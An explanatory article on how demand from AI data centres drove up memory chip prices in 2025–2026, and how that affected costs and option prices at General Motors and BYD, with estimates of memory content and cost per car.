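# The AI memory shortage and car prices at General Motors and BYD

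## What happened, and why do cars need memory chips?

The AI memory shortage is a scarcity of memory chips that began in late 2025, when companies building data centres for artificial intelligence started buying more memory than chipmakers could supply. Prices rose for other buyers as well, and in 2026 carmakers began to report the cost. General Motors (GM), the Detroit company that makes Chevrolet, GMC, Buick and Cadillac vehicles, listed memory as one of several items in a cost increase of up to $2 billion for the year. BYD, a Chinese maker of electric and hybrid cars, raised the price of an optional driver assistance package by about 21% and blamed memory prices.

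News reports often tell the two cases as one event, but they happened months apart.

- 27 January 2026: General Motors' *GM releases 2025 financial results and 2026 guidance* (2026) opened the year's guidance, which is a company's published forecast of its own results.
- 28 April 2026: BYD announced that its package would cost more from 1 May, according to Gasgoo's *BYD Announces Price Increase for 'God's Eye' B Option* (2026). On the same day GM raised its forecast of added costs from at most $1.5 billion to as much as $2 billion, as told in Bloomberg's *GM Warns ‘Across the Board’ Inflation to Put a Damper on Profit* (2026).
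- 21 July 2026: GM reported its second quarter in General Motors' *GM releases 2026 second-quarter results, raises full-year 2026 guidance* (2026) and left the April cost forecast as it was.
- 23 July 2026: Nikkei Asia, a Japanese business publication, ran "AI-driven soaring memory costs force carmakers to weigh price hikes" and put GM and BYD in one story. Seo (2026), in *Automakers say new car prices are likely to rise*, summarised it the same day.
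- 20 October 2026: GM published its third quarter in General Motors' *GM releases 2026 third-quarter results and updates full-year 2026 guidance* (2026). It now expected added costs of about $2 billion, the top of its earlier range, according to a Reuters report, KSL's *GM shares sink as automaker signals rising cost pressures*.

So when the Nikkei Asia story appeared, BYD's higher price was almost twelve weeks old, and investors had known GM's figure since April.

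### The kinds of memory

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data a computer is using. It stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting its contents, and it loses them when the power goes off. Computers use it because a processor can read and change data in DRAM hundreds of times faster than it can reach stored files.

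LPDDR is a low-power type of DRAM used in phones and in the computers of modern cars. All About Industries, a trade site, says it is already standard in digital cockpits, the screens and computers around the driver. The number at the end gives the generation, so LPDDR5 is newer than LPDDR4. DDR4 is the counterpart of LPDDR4 without the power savings.

NAND flash keeps its contents without power because it traps electric charge behind a layer of insulation. It is slower than DRAM and much cheaper for the same capacity. In a car, it stores navigation, entertainment and log data. It usually comes in one of two standard packages, eMMC or the faster UFS.

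High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked several layers high and placed right beside an AI processor. S&P Global (2026) describes it as data-centre memory, with several stacks for each graphics processor. HBM matters to carmakers mainly because the companies that make it also make the DRAM that goes into cars. All About Industries reports that some premium cars now use HBM too, to run large AI models on board, and that may be true of a few car models.

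Automotive-grade memory has to survive heat, cold and years of vibration, and testing a part for vehicle use takes months or years, as Tom's Hardware's *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars* explains. Safety validation alone takes two to three years, according to Seo. Carmakers therefore can't simply buy the memory that laptop makers buy, and manufacturers tend to keep a design once it has passed. Bouchaud and S (2025), writing for S&P Global, found that most cars planned for production in 2028 still had cockpit and driver assistance designs built around DDR4 and LPDDR4. Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption* lists the same older generations in engine control units. Chipmakers are phasing out these generations.

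### What memory does in a car

The driver assistance computer is the clearest example of why cars need memory chips. A driver assistance system consists of sensors, computers and software that steer, brake or navigate while a human driver remains responsible. A camera that records eight million pixels at two bytes per pixel and thirty frames a second produces 480 megabytes every second, and a car may have ten such cameras. Each camera writes its frames into DRAM. The processor reads each frame, runs a neural network over it to find lanes, vehicles and people, and compares the result with earlier frames to work out what is moving and where. New frames then overwrite the old ones, since almost none of the data matters a minute later. The network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, also have to stay in DRAM because the processor needs them for every frame.

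Some cars add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each returning pulse gives one point in space, and the points form a "point cloud" of the surroundings. AUTOUA (2026), a motoring site, attributes the large memory needs of BYD's package to the size of these clouds, but this is probably only part of the explanation. A lidar that returns 1.5 million points a second, at sixteen bytes a point, produces 24 megabytes a second, far less than a single camera does. The software that combines lidar and camera data, and the larger networks that come with it, likely use more memory than the points.

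City driving also demands more of the system than motorway driving. On a motorway, traffic mostly moves one way and nobody crosses on foot. City streets have junctions, cyclists, parked vans and people stepping out from behind them, so the computer has to follow more objects and predict more possible paths for each. BYD's God's Eye B package can navigate city streets, which Caixin's *BYD Hikes Price of Driver-Assistance System as Memory Chip Costs Surge* (2026) describes as a technically demanding feature that calls for higher performance.

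The central screen is the other large user of memory. Its computer holds the visible part of the map, the reversing camera's picture, the music player and perhaps a voice assistant in DRAM at once. According to S&P Global, the cockpit features that use the most memory are large displays, advanced graphics and generative AI assistants. The instrument display behind the steering wheel needs very little by comparison. An older estimate from TrendForce, a memory market research firm, gave it two or four gigabits (a quarter or half of a gigabyte). For cars released in 2026, Tom's Hardware cites 4 to 16 gigabytes for the central screen's system and 8 to 32 for driver assistance and safety.

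Flash, which is slower than DRAM, stores the maps, operating software and recordings while the car is parked. When the driver starts the car, the computers copy what they need from flash into DRAM. Software updates also need flash space, since a new version usually has to be downloaded in full before it replaces the old one. Updates come in through the gateway, the computer that connects the car's internal networks with the outside world. S&P Global (2025) put the flash in a connected gateway at 32 to 128 gigabytes.

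Carmakers have few easy ways to use less memory. European rules require many driver assistance features, and safety ratings reward others. Screens use a lot of memory, but they are often what sells a car, especially in China. S&P Global expects manufacturers short of DRAM to shift production towards expensive models, which use more memory but earn more money, before they remove features.

### Contract prices, spot prices and who buys the chips

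Reports of sharply rising memory prices often don't specify whether they are contract or spot prices. A contract price is what a chipmaker and a regular buyer agree on for a period, often a quarter. A spot price is what a buyer pays for immediate delivery.

Outsiders can follow spot prices fairly closely, but contract prices are harder to see because the terms are confidential and vary with the customer, the volume and market conditions. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking service, estimates contract prices once a month by asking PC makers what they bought and chipmakers what they sold. Because the buyers it surveys are PC makers, its estimates are at best a rough guide to what a car company pays.

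Spot and contract prices can move in opposite directions. In July 2019, spot prices rose by 24% on average while the contract price of a common DRAM module fell by 10.5%, from $28.50 to $25.50. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) explains that the spot market was too small to absorb chipmakers' unsold stock, so large buyers still got their discount. In early March 2026, TrendForce (2026) found that spot prices were above contract prices, buyers were waiting, and talks on second-quarter contracts had not yet begun. Such a gap usually means the next contracts will cost more.

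Through January 2026, automotive memory prices rose much less than DRAM spot prices. The consulting firm Kearney found that spot prices rose by roughly 450% between September 2025 and January 2026, according to Carscoops' *AI Is Eating All The Chips Your Next Car Needs*. S&P Global estimated that prices for automotive LPDDR4 rose about 70% over the year to January. The gap may have narrowed since then. Zhang Xinghai, chairman of the Chinese carmaker Seres, said in June that automotive memory prices had recently risen fivefold, according to Seo.

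Many carmakers don't buy memory chips themselves. They order finished parts, such as driver assistance computers or screen units, from suppliers that buy the memory inside. BMW told reporters that it buys no memory chips directly and relies on long-term agreements with the suppliers that do. According to Counterpoint Research, a technology research firm, the American memory maker Micron has long-term agreements with suppliers including Astemo, Denso, Harman, Hyundai Mobis, Joynext, Qualcomm and Visteon, and separate agreements with the carmakers Ford and GM. Few companies sell automotive memory. Samsung had 40% of the market last year and Micron had 36%, according to The Investor's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron race to dominate automotive memory*.

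When a carmaker buys memory chips through a supplier, a rise in memory prices reaches it later and is harder to identify. The chipmaker charges the supplier more, and the supplier absorbs some of the increase or asks the carmaker for more money at the next negotiation. The carmaker then sees a higher price for the whole screen unit, in which memory is only one component.

### A cost, an option and a car

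A carmaker may pay more for memory without charging its customers more. The shortage can raise the maker's costs, the price of an option, or the price of the car itself, and headlines tend to merge the three. Tom's Hardware put GM's cost warning and BYD's option price under the claim that the shortage "is now increasing the price of cars", and Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?* counts cars among the goods that memory has made more expensive.

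GM's expected $2 billion in added costs will reduce its profit unless the company recovers the money somewhere. The sum covers much more than memory. EconoTimes' *GM Expects $2 Billion in Commodity Inflation* (2026) notes that it includes raw materials and logistics as well as DRAM. In July, GM kept this forecast but raised its forecast of EBIT-adjusted, its main profit measure (earnings before interest and tax, excluding items it treats as exceptional), by half a billion dollars. Savings elsewhere, such as on warranty repairs, helped offset the added costs.

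BYD's 21% increase applies only to the price of an optional package, which rose by 2,100 yuan. SMM's *BYD Officially Announces Price Increase* (2026) states that the cars' list prices, meaning the maker's suggested retail prices before options and discounts, did not change, so customers who skip the package pay nothing extra. For a car with a list price of 150,000 yuan, the increase would raise the total with the package from 159,900 to 162,000 yuan, or 1.3%.

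GM also forecast a rise in its car prices, which Carscoops' *GM Now Expects New Car Prices To Rise This Year* and other reports that drew on Nikkei Asia wrongly gave as 0.3%. GM's chief financial officer, Paul Jacobson, said on the July earnings call that the rise would be around 0.5% for North America, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *通用汽車 (GM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). He expected a smaller gain in the second half of the year, because prices would then be compared with months when GM had already raised prices for its 2026 models. Part of the 0.5% therefore comes from price increases that GM made in 2025, months before it raised its cost forecast in April 2026.

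Pass-through is economists' term for the share of a cost increase that buyers pay. If memory adds $100 to the cost of building a car and the price rises by $40 as a result, the pass-through is 40%. Calculating it requires both the added cost and the resulting price increase, and GM has not disclosed how much of its added cost is memory.

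## Why does demand from AI data centres raise the price of memory for cars?

AI data centres and cars mostly use different memory products, but the same three companies make most of both and can make them on many of the same production lines. When cloud companies want more memory than those lines can produce, the chipmakers sell them a larger share of the output, and other customers pay more for the rest.

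### What AI servers need

An AI server uses HBM and ordinary DRAM for different jobs. The graphics processors that run a model must read its weights repeatedly, and stacks of HBM beside each processor supply the weights quickly enough. Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, puts the speed of one stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell processors, at 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes a second. A module of DDR5, the current ordinary DRAM for computers, transfers 50 to 100 gigabytes a second. The server's central processors, which prepare data and run the software around the model, use ordinary DRAM on plug-in boards called RDIMMs.

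In 2026, RDIMMs probably did as much as HBM to raise prices, though early accounts of the shortage were mostly about HBM. Inference, which means answering users' requests with a finished model, takes general-purpose servers as well as specialised AI ones. So do AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. Cloud companies were therefore shifting their priorities towards general-purpose servers and buying RDIMMs in a wider range of sizes, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). In the third quarter, North American cloud companies that had already signed multi-year supply agreements ordered still more RDIMMs. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), citing TrendForce's figures, gives these orders as the main reason contract prices rose that quarter.

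Data centres also need flash for their solid-state drives. TrendForce expected demand for these drives, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80% in 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

Cloud companies can outbid almost any other buyer of memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast that the largest of them would raise their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and that 47% of that spending would go on memory. The consulting firm Deloitte puts memory's share much lower, at roughly 30% of data centre investment. The two firms may be counting different companies or different kinds of spending. Both shares are partly a result of the shortage, since higher prices make memory a larger part of the budget.

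### How chipmakers choose between customers

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States together earned 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq. CXMT, a Chinese company, had 9.5% in the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Bouchaud and S put the three big makers' share of automotive DRAM at 88%.

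Chipmakers build memory on thin discs of silicon called wafers, which they later cut into chips. The number of wafers a factory can process hardly changes in the short run. Jishnu and Ansari (2026), in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, point out that the same lines make HBM and standard DRAM, so a chipmaker has to choose which to make on each wafer.

The price of car memory therefore depends on what another customer would pay for the same wafer. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a wafer sells for $10,000 as car memory and would sell for $18,000 as server memory. The chipmaker gives up $8,000 on every wafer it keeps for cars. It will want most of that back from the carmaker, although the car chip costs no more to make than before. Bouchaud and S expected this in 2026 and 2027. They thought carmakers would get the volume they needed if they paid as much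 per wafer as other customers would, and that new contracts would cost 70% to 100% more than in 2025.

Chipmakers' profits fit this account. Micron forecast a gross margin of 81% for its third fiscal quarter of 2026, up from a record 75% the quarter before, according to TrendForce's *While DDR5 Margins Reportedly Surpass HBM* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, so it would not have widened like this if higher production costs had caused the price increases.

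The same article reports that by March 2026 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, was saying that the company's other memory had higher margins than its HBM. Naji attributes chipmakers' move into HBM to its higher revenue and profit per wafer, an advantage it did have when the move began. Micron had allocated all its HBM for 2026 by the end of 2025 (S&P Global, 2026), so HBM probably missed much of the later price rise. Carmakers were then competing with buyers of ordinary server memory at least as much as with buyers of HBM.

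### Why HBM takes more silicon

Part of each HBM chip holds no data, so HBM uses more wafer area per bit than ordinary memory. The chip needs that space for vertical wires, which pass through the silicon to the layers above and below, and for the circuits of a very wide connection to the processor. In HBM4, the newest generation, this connection has 2,048 data lines per stack.

The maker then loses more chips when it thins, stacks and bonds them, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer in a twelve-layer stack had a 98% chance of surviving, only about 78% of stacks would work.

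Among memory makers, Micron talks most openly about how much ordinary DRAM it gives up to make HBM. In August 2026 its executive vice president Sumit Sadana said that Micron gives up around 300 bits of ordinary DRAM for every 100 bits of HBM3E it produces, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). Sadana expected the ratio to approach four to one by HBM4E, which Micron plans to ramp up in 2027. Micron started shipping HBM4 in March 2026, so its current ratio is probably a little above three to one. The ratios at Samsung and SK Hynix may be somewhat different.

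For example, a factory might make 100 wafers of ordinary DRAM and then switch 10 of them to HBM production. One unit here is the number of bits on one wafer of ordinary DRAM.

| | Before | After, at 3 to 1 | After, at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers of ordinary DRAM | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Units of ordinary DRAM | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Units of HBM | 0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Total units | 100 | 93.3 | 92.5 |

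At three to one, the supply of ordinary DRAM falls by 10% and the total number of bits by about 6.7%. Going to four to one has a larger effect than the table shows, because AI companies want a certain amount of HBM, however many wafers it takes. To make the same 3.3 units at four to one, the factory would have to move 13.3 wafers to HBM, and the supply of ordinary DRAM would fall by 13.3%.

Real output has not fallen like this, because chipmakers keep shrinking the memory cells to fit more bits on each wafer. DRAM shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were about 4% higher than a year earlier, while revenue was 369% higher, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Customers wanted far more DRAM than this small increase provided. New factories would help, but each costs $15 billion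 to $20 billion and takes several years, as CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* notes.

Prices rose so steeply because few customers can do without memory. Servers need it to run, and a carmaker can't finish a car without a memory chip for its screen. TrendForce found that once cloud companies accepted higher prices, other buyers did too, to keep their allocation.

### Why carmakers are badly placed

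Carmakers buy only a small share of the world's memory chips. The most widely quoted figures come from the consulting firm AlixPartners. Carscoops, drawing on Nikkei Asia, reported in July that AlixPartners put AI's share of global DRAM use at 32%, rising to 48% by 2028, and the car industry's at roughly 10%. In its own press release, AlixPartners (2026) forecast that data centres would double their share of "key memory demand" to almost 50% by 2028. That implies a starting share of about 25%, so the 32% may be for a later base year. The release gives no figure for cars.

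The 10% looks too high. TechInsights' *2025 Automotive Memory Vendor Share* (2026) estimates that automotive memory of all kinds, flash included, brought in about $8.1 billion in 2025. Total DRAM revenue for that year can be worked out from two quarterly reports:

- TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) gives $53.6 billion for the fourth quarter, which implies $41.4 billion for the third.
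- I-Connect007's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%, SK hynix Expands Market Share* gives $31.6 billion for the second quarter, which implies $27.0 billion for the first.

Revenue for the four quarters totals about $154 billion. Even if all $8.1 billion had gone on DRAM, cars would have accounted for only 5.3% of that revenue, and the true share must be lower because some of the money went on flash. AlixPartners may have counted bits instead of dollars, but then carmakers would have paid at most about half the average price per bit. That is possible because expensive HBM raises the average, but it seems unlikely for parts that need special testing.

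Estimates of AI's share vary even more.

- TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) relays a projection of nearly 20% of DRAM supply. It converts HBM and fast graphics memory into the ordinary DRAM that the same wafers could have held.
- CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from a Washington think tank, puts data centres at 50% to 70% of all memory chips.

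The higher range covers whole data centres, including servers that do no AI work. The 20% projection mainly covers high-speed memory and probably leaves out most RDIMMs. AlixPartners' 32% is a plausible figure for AI alone, but no one can measure AI's share exactly because the same RDIMMs are used for AI and other work.

Carmakers are also slow to change suppliers because automotive-grade memory takes so long to test. CSIS sees this as the reason they depend so heavily on their current chipmakers. Stockpiling also has limits because, as Bouchaud and S note, a memory chip meant for one vehicle system often won't fit another.

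The third weakness is that many cars use DDR4 and LPDDR4, which chipmakers are retiring to free production lines for newer memory. In August 2026, the three big memory makers had different plans for the automotive versions, according to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Crisis in the Automotive Industry* (2026).

| Maker | Plans for automotive DDR4 and LPDDR4 |
|---|---|
| Micron | Will continue, and is expanding production. It is the only one of the three with a public commitment. |
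| Samsung | Stopped taking orders for the phone versions in April 2026. Reportedly keeps the automotive versions until the first quarter of 2027, perhaps longer. |
| SK Hynix | Has extended DDR4 production through 2026 and has announced nothing for cars after that. |

In December 2025, Bouchaud and S estimated that the supply of automotive memory would last until the end of 2027 and then quickly become unavailable at any price. Micron's commitment has since made this less likely, but the ten most common cockpit designs planned for 2028 all relied on the older generations of memory.

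Old chips normally get cheaper, but these became more expensive because the big makers cut production faster than customers could redesign their products. Han (2026), in *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices*, reported in July that prices for older chips were rising in that quarter's contract talks. Smaller Taiwanese companies took over some of the orders. Revenue at one of them, Nanya, rose from $1.55 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $4.18 billion in the third. But TrendForce, in *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), judged that Taiwan's extra DDR4 would not fully make up for the big makers' cuts.

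Switching from LPDDR4 to LPDDR5 only partly solves the problem. S&P Global finds that carmakers that switched early are less exposed, because chipmakers are investing in the newer generations. However, AI servers use LPDDR5X, a faster version of LPDDR5, so carmakers that switch compete more directly with data centres. Counterpoint Research observes that data centres get priority for the most advanced production.

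### How far prices have risen

TrendForce's series for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) is the most complete public record of prices. The figures below are quarter-on-quarter changes in contract prices.

| Quarter | Change in contract price | Kind of figure | Revenue, all DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | up 45–50% | outcome | $53.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | up 93–98% | outcome | $97 billion |
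| Q2 2026 | up 58–63% | forecast from June | $154.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | up 13–18% | estimate from October | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 | up 10–15% | forecast from December | |

Evertiq (2026) gives the figure for late 2025, and TrendForce gives the one for early 2026. The price of conventional DRAM slightly more than tripled over the first two quarters of 2026.

The second-quarter forecast seems to have been about right. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* reports that revenue grew by 59.5% while bit shipments grew only modestly, so the average price rose by a little less than that. HBM held the average down, so conventional DRAM prices must have risen faster. The third-quarter estimate may be somewhat low, because revenue grew by 24.5%, although larger shipments could also explain the difference.

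Prices were still rising in the autumn, but more slowly. The average contract price of a common one-gigabyte DDR4 chip rose from $26 in September to $27.50 in October, according to 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026). The same chip cost $2.90 when DRAMeXchange began tracking it in June 2016. TrendForce expected another slight increase in November. On 18 November it repeated its forecast of a 10% to 15% rise for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Evertiq says price growth is slowing because long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half the volume that customers buy, and because PC and phone makers can't absorb much higher prices.

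These figures help to explain a claim that Carscoops made in July, again in a story based on Nikkei Asia, that DRAM chips cost six times what they did a year earlier. The story names neither a product nor a kind of price. Other measures give these multiples:

| What the figure measures | Period | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM spot prices, from Kearney | September 2025 to January 2026 | about 5.5 |
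| Conventional DRAM contract prices, compounded from TrendForce | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 5.0 to 5.7 |
| Average price of all DRAM, from Counterpoint's revenue and shipments | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | about 4.5 |
| Automotive LPDDR4, from S&P Global | January 2025 to January 2026 | about 1.7 |

A sixfold price rise fairly describes some ordinary DRAM in mid-2026, especially on the spot market, but it is too high for DRAM as a whole and a poor guide to what carmakers were paying at the start of the year. The fivefold rise that the chairman of Seres described in June is closer to what they were paying, but it is one executive's account and might describe the worst cases.

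Among types of memory with a regularly published price, phone memory is the most similar to car memory. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* projected that its price would rise 8% to 13% in the third quarter of 2026, less than for conventional DRAM as a whole. Phone makers had large stocks and weak sales, and they had stopped accepting whatever price the chipmakers quoted.

The year-on-year multiple will shrink even if prices keep rising, because later prices will be compared with those from months when memory was already expensive. If TrendForce's forecast for the fourth quarter is right, conventional DRAM will cost 3.8 to 4.4 times what it did in the fourth quarter of 2025.

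Flash prices have risen too, with NAND contract prices up by 13% to 18% in the third quarter and forecast to rise another 15% to 20% in the fourth, according to Evertiq. But conditions vary widely between the types that carmakers buy. Flash in eMMC and UFS packages became easier to get in the third quarter as phone makers cut their orders, according to TrendForce. By contrast, the price of SLC flash, a durable type that stores one bit in each cell, rose by 5% to 10% in October alone. 财联社 attributes this to demand from cars, industrial equipment and satellites, so carmakers are themselves helping to push up the price in this small part of the market.

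### Causes other than AI

The shortage stems partly from an earlier glut. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. Chipmakers lost heavily, and S&P Global says this made them cautious about investing just as data centre demand took off. Some factories that would have eased the shortage in 2026 probably went unfunded in 2023.

Prices had also begun to recover before the shortage became severe. I-Connect007 reports that contract prices for most DRAM products were rising again by the second quarter of 2025, with PC and phone makers as well as cloud companies buying more. October 2026 was the DDR4 chip's nineteenth monthly price increase in a row, according to Rojas (2026) in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, so the increases began in about April 2025. Comparisons with mid-2025 therefore include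 some ordinary recovery from low prices, but this can't explain much of the total because the largest jump by far came in the first quarter of 2026.

Chipmakers have also held back supply on purpose. IDC (2026), a market research firm, says that "deliberate supply discipline" made the shortage worse, as the big producers put profit ahead of volume. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two or three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that total shipments would grow in the fourth quarter, but Han's sources may have been describing what smaller customers could expect to receive. Deliberate cuts are also difficult to separate from the effect of AI. A carmaker waiting for chips can't easily tell whether a chipmaker stopped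 a DDR4 line to meet AI demand for server memory or left the line idle to prop up the price.

Stockpiling added to demand. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, mentions reports of hoarding by both street traders and large manufacturers. PC makers built up large stocks of solid-state drives in the first half of 2026, and by October they were buying DRAM ahead of a shortage expected in 2027. Bouchaud and S had warned that panic buying by the car industry could itself create an artificial shortage. But most of this buying would not have happened without the demand from data centres, because people hoard when they expect a shortage.

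The best evidence that AI is the main cause is that memory prices kept rising while demand from other buyers weakened. By the autumn of 2026, expensive memory was hurting laptop sales and phone production. In earlier memory booms, weakness in such large markets would normally have brought prices down, but this time cloud companies kept ordering. The recovery from the 2023 glut would probably have made memory more expensive anyway, but it is hard to see how it could have produced a fivefold increase in a year without the cloud companies' orders.

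## How much memory does a car contain, and what does it cost?

A jump in memory prices adds little to the cost of a car with one small screen but far more to the cost of a car that can navigate city streets, which needs several times as much memory.

### Gigabytes per car

These are rough figures for cars on sale in 2026.

| Kind of car | DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | a few gigabytes | 8 gigabytes or more |
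| Typical new car | about 16 gigabytes | roughly 75 to 260 gigabytes |
| Car with city-street driver assistance | 40 to more than 100 gigabytes | 500 to 1,500 gigabytes |

A typical car contains 16 gigabytes of DRAM, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). The figure is for a car below Level 2, the level at which a car steers and controls its speed at the same time under a driver's supervision. Micron's *Automotive Megatrends and Their Impact on Memory and Storage* had forecast the same amount for 2025. Micron sells the chips, but its figures are broadly in line with Gasgoo's *Rising memory chip prices keep automakers under pressure for another year*, which gives a few gigabytes for traditional cars, 16 to 32 for most "intelligent" models and 64 to 128 for flagships.

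Estimates of flash differ much more. Micron's white paper forecast 204 gigabytes of flash in the average 2025 car, but another Micron page put DRAM and flash together at about 90 gigabytes for that year, which leaves only about 74 for flash. The same page gives a combined figure of 278 gigabytes for 2026. *存储芯片涨价冲击汽车业，车企如何破局* (张, 2026) treats that figure as what cars now carry, but it is an old forecast that S&P Global made for Micron. There is even less evidence for basic cars. All About Industries mentions 8-gigabyte eMMC chips in infotainment systems, and a simple car may need little more than one of these.

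For the most advanced cars, TrendForce's *How Much Memory Does a Modern Vehicle Need?* relays a breakdown of DRAM by system:

- The driving computer has 32 or 64 gigabytes. Tesla's HW 4.0 has 32, this year's AI 4+ has 64, and Nvidia sells its Drive Orin platform in both sizes.
- The screens and their software take 16 to 24 gigabytes in BMW's newest models and 24 in a Mercedes-Benz.
- An AI assistant that runs inside the car needs at least 4 to 12 gigabytes.
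- The remaining control units need 4 to 8 gigabytes.

These add up to between 56 and 108 gigabytes. The article's minimum is 40 gigabytes, so that figure probably covers cars with a smaller driving computer or no assistant. The Investor puts premium cars at close to 70 gigabytes.

Cars that can handle city streets vary in how much memory their computers have. BYD's God's Eye B uses an Nvidia Orin X chip with 16 to 64 gigabytes of DRAM, according to Gasgoo's *Soaring Chip Costs Force Another Automaker to Raise Prices*. Counterpoint Research lists four 16-gigabyte memory parts, or 64 gigabytes in total, for each driving chip from two other Chinese makers, XPeng and Li Auto. Micron estimates that Level 4 cars, which drive themselves without supervision in limited areas, need more than 300 gigabytes.

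Cars with more software and cameras need more flash storage. TrendForce estimates that software updates take about 50 gigabytes and image data from the driving system another 100 to 300. In total, a Tesla has around 500 gigabytes and a Mercedes-Benz as much as 1,000 to 1,500.

### What the memory cost in 2025

Huayuan Securities, a Chinese brokerage, estimated that in November 2025 a Chinese-built car contained more than $70 of memory and a Japanese one roughly $30, according to Carscoops.

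The gap between Chinese and Japanese cars comes mostly from their equipment. S&P Global finds the most DRAM in cars from Tesla and China's electric start-ups, which include advanced displays, AI features and automated driving as standard. Japanese makers sell more cars with modest screens and simpler driver assistance. A basic Chinese car probably contains much less than $70 of memory, and a Japanese luxury car much more than $30. The value of the memory varies more between classes of car than between the two countries. Bouchaud and S estimate that in 2025 the smallest class of car contained around $24 of DRAM on average, and premium cars with advanced screens and driver assistance more than $150.

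Huayuan's figures look somewhat low against the size of the market. TechInsights puts automotive memory at $8.1 billion in 2025, and Micron forecast 97 million car sales in its white paper. That works out to about $84 per car, more than Huayuan's figure for either country. American and European cars may raise the average, or Huayuan may have counted only DRAM. Manufacturers were also already stockpiling, so some of the $8.1 billion may have been spent on memory that had not yet been installed in cars.

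Memory prices were already rising by November 2025, so Huayuan's estimates may include part of the increase. Carmakers on long contracts would not have paid much of it yet.

### A formula for the added cost

If a car keeps the same amount of memory, its extra cost depends on two numbers:

*added cost per car = earlier memory cost × (price multiple − 1)*

The formula subtracts one because the carmaker was already paying the earlier cost. If memory that cost $70 triples in price, the carmaker pays $210, which is $140 more than before.

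| Price multiple | Added cost, from $30 | Added cost, from $70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $30 | $70 |
| 3 | $60 | $140 |
| 6 | $150 | $350 |

The result runs from $30 to $350 per car, and most of that range comes from uncertainty about the multiple.

The earlier cost and the multiple also have to start from the same date, because combining a November cost with a multiple that starts in the summer counts part of the increase twice. Suppose a carmaker's memory costs had already risen by 40% when Huayuan made its estimate. The $70 would then have been $50 before the shortage, and a sixfold rise from $50 would add $250, not $350.

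Published figures for automotive memory imply quite different multiples:

- Prices of automotive DDR4 had risen 150% since September 2025 and those of DDR5 300%, according to TrendForce figures in All About Industries. That makes multiples of 2.5 and 4.
- In June 2026 Gasgoo cited a report by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV that automotive memory had gone up by roughly 180% in three months, a multiple of 2.8.
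- An executive at a car industry forum in Chongqing described a memory chip that went from 20 yuan to 100, a multiple of 5. Gasgoo names neither the executive nor the chip.
- The Investor, drawing on a Reuters story from July, gives a rise of roughly 70% since December. That matches S&P Global's figure for the year to January, so Reuters may have attached an old number to a later period.

Micron's accounts are better evidence, because they show what customers paid. Revenue at its automotive and embedded unit rose 57% in the quarter it reported in March, even though the unit shipped less memory, so the average price rose by more than 57%. The Investor reports that revenue then rose from $2.7 billion to $4.6 billion in the next quarter, to about 2.7 times its level two quarters earlier. If shipments stayed roughly level, the price rose by about the same multiple. The unit also sells to industrial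 customers, but it seems fair to estimate that the average carmaker was paying two to three times as much for memory by the early summer of 2026. Paying six times as much would have been unusual at that point.

### Contracts and stocks

Carmakers often sign contracts that fix both price and volume. An insider at a leading Chinese carmaker told Gasgoo that a supplier who raised the price mid-contract would be in breach and would owe far higher damages than in consumer electronics. Such a contract keeps the carmaker's memory price unchanged until it expires, when the carmaker has to renegotiate at market rates.

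Most carmakers have several contracts with different end dates, so their memory costs rise in stages. If the price triples for half of a car's memory and stays the same for the other half, the total memory cost doubles. A car that had $70 of memory then costs $70 more to build, and the increase reaches $140 only when the remaining contract expires.

Stockpiled chips also soften cost increases, but for a shorter time. Li Bin, the chief executive of the Chinese electric carmaker Nio, said in an interview that stock from 2025 softened the increase in the first quarter of 2026 and that the full pressure came in the second (黄, 2026, *李斌拆解蔚来单车成本账*).

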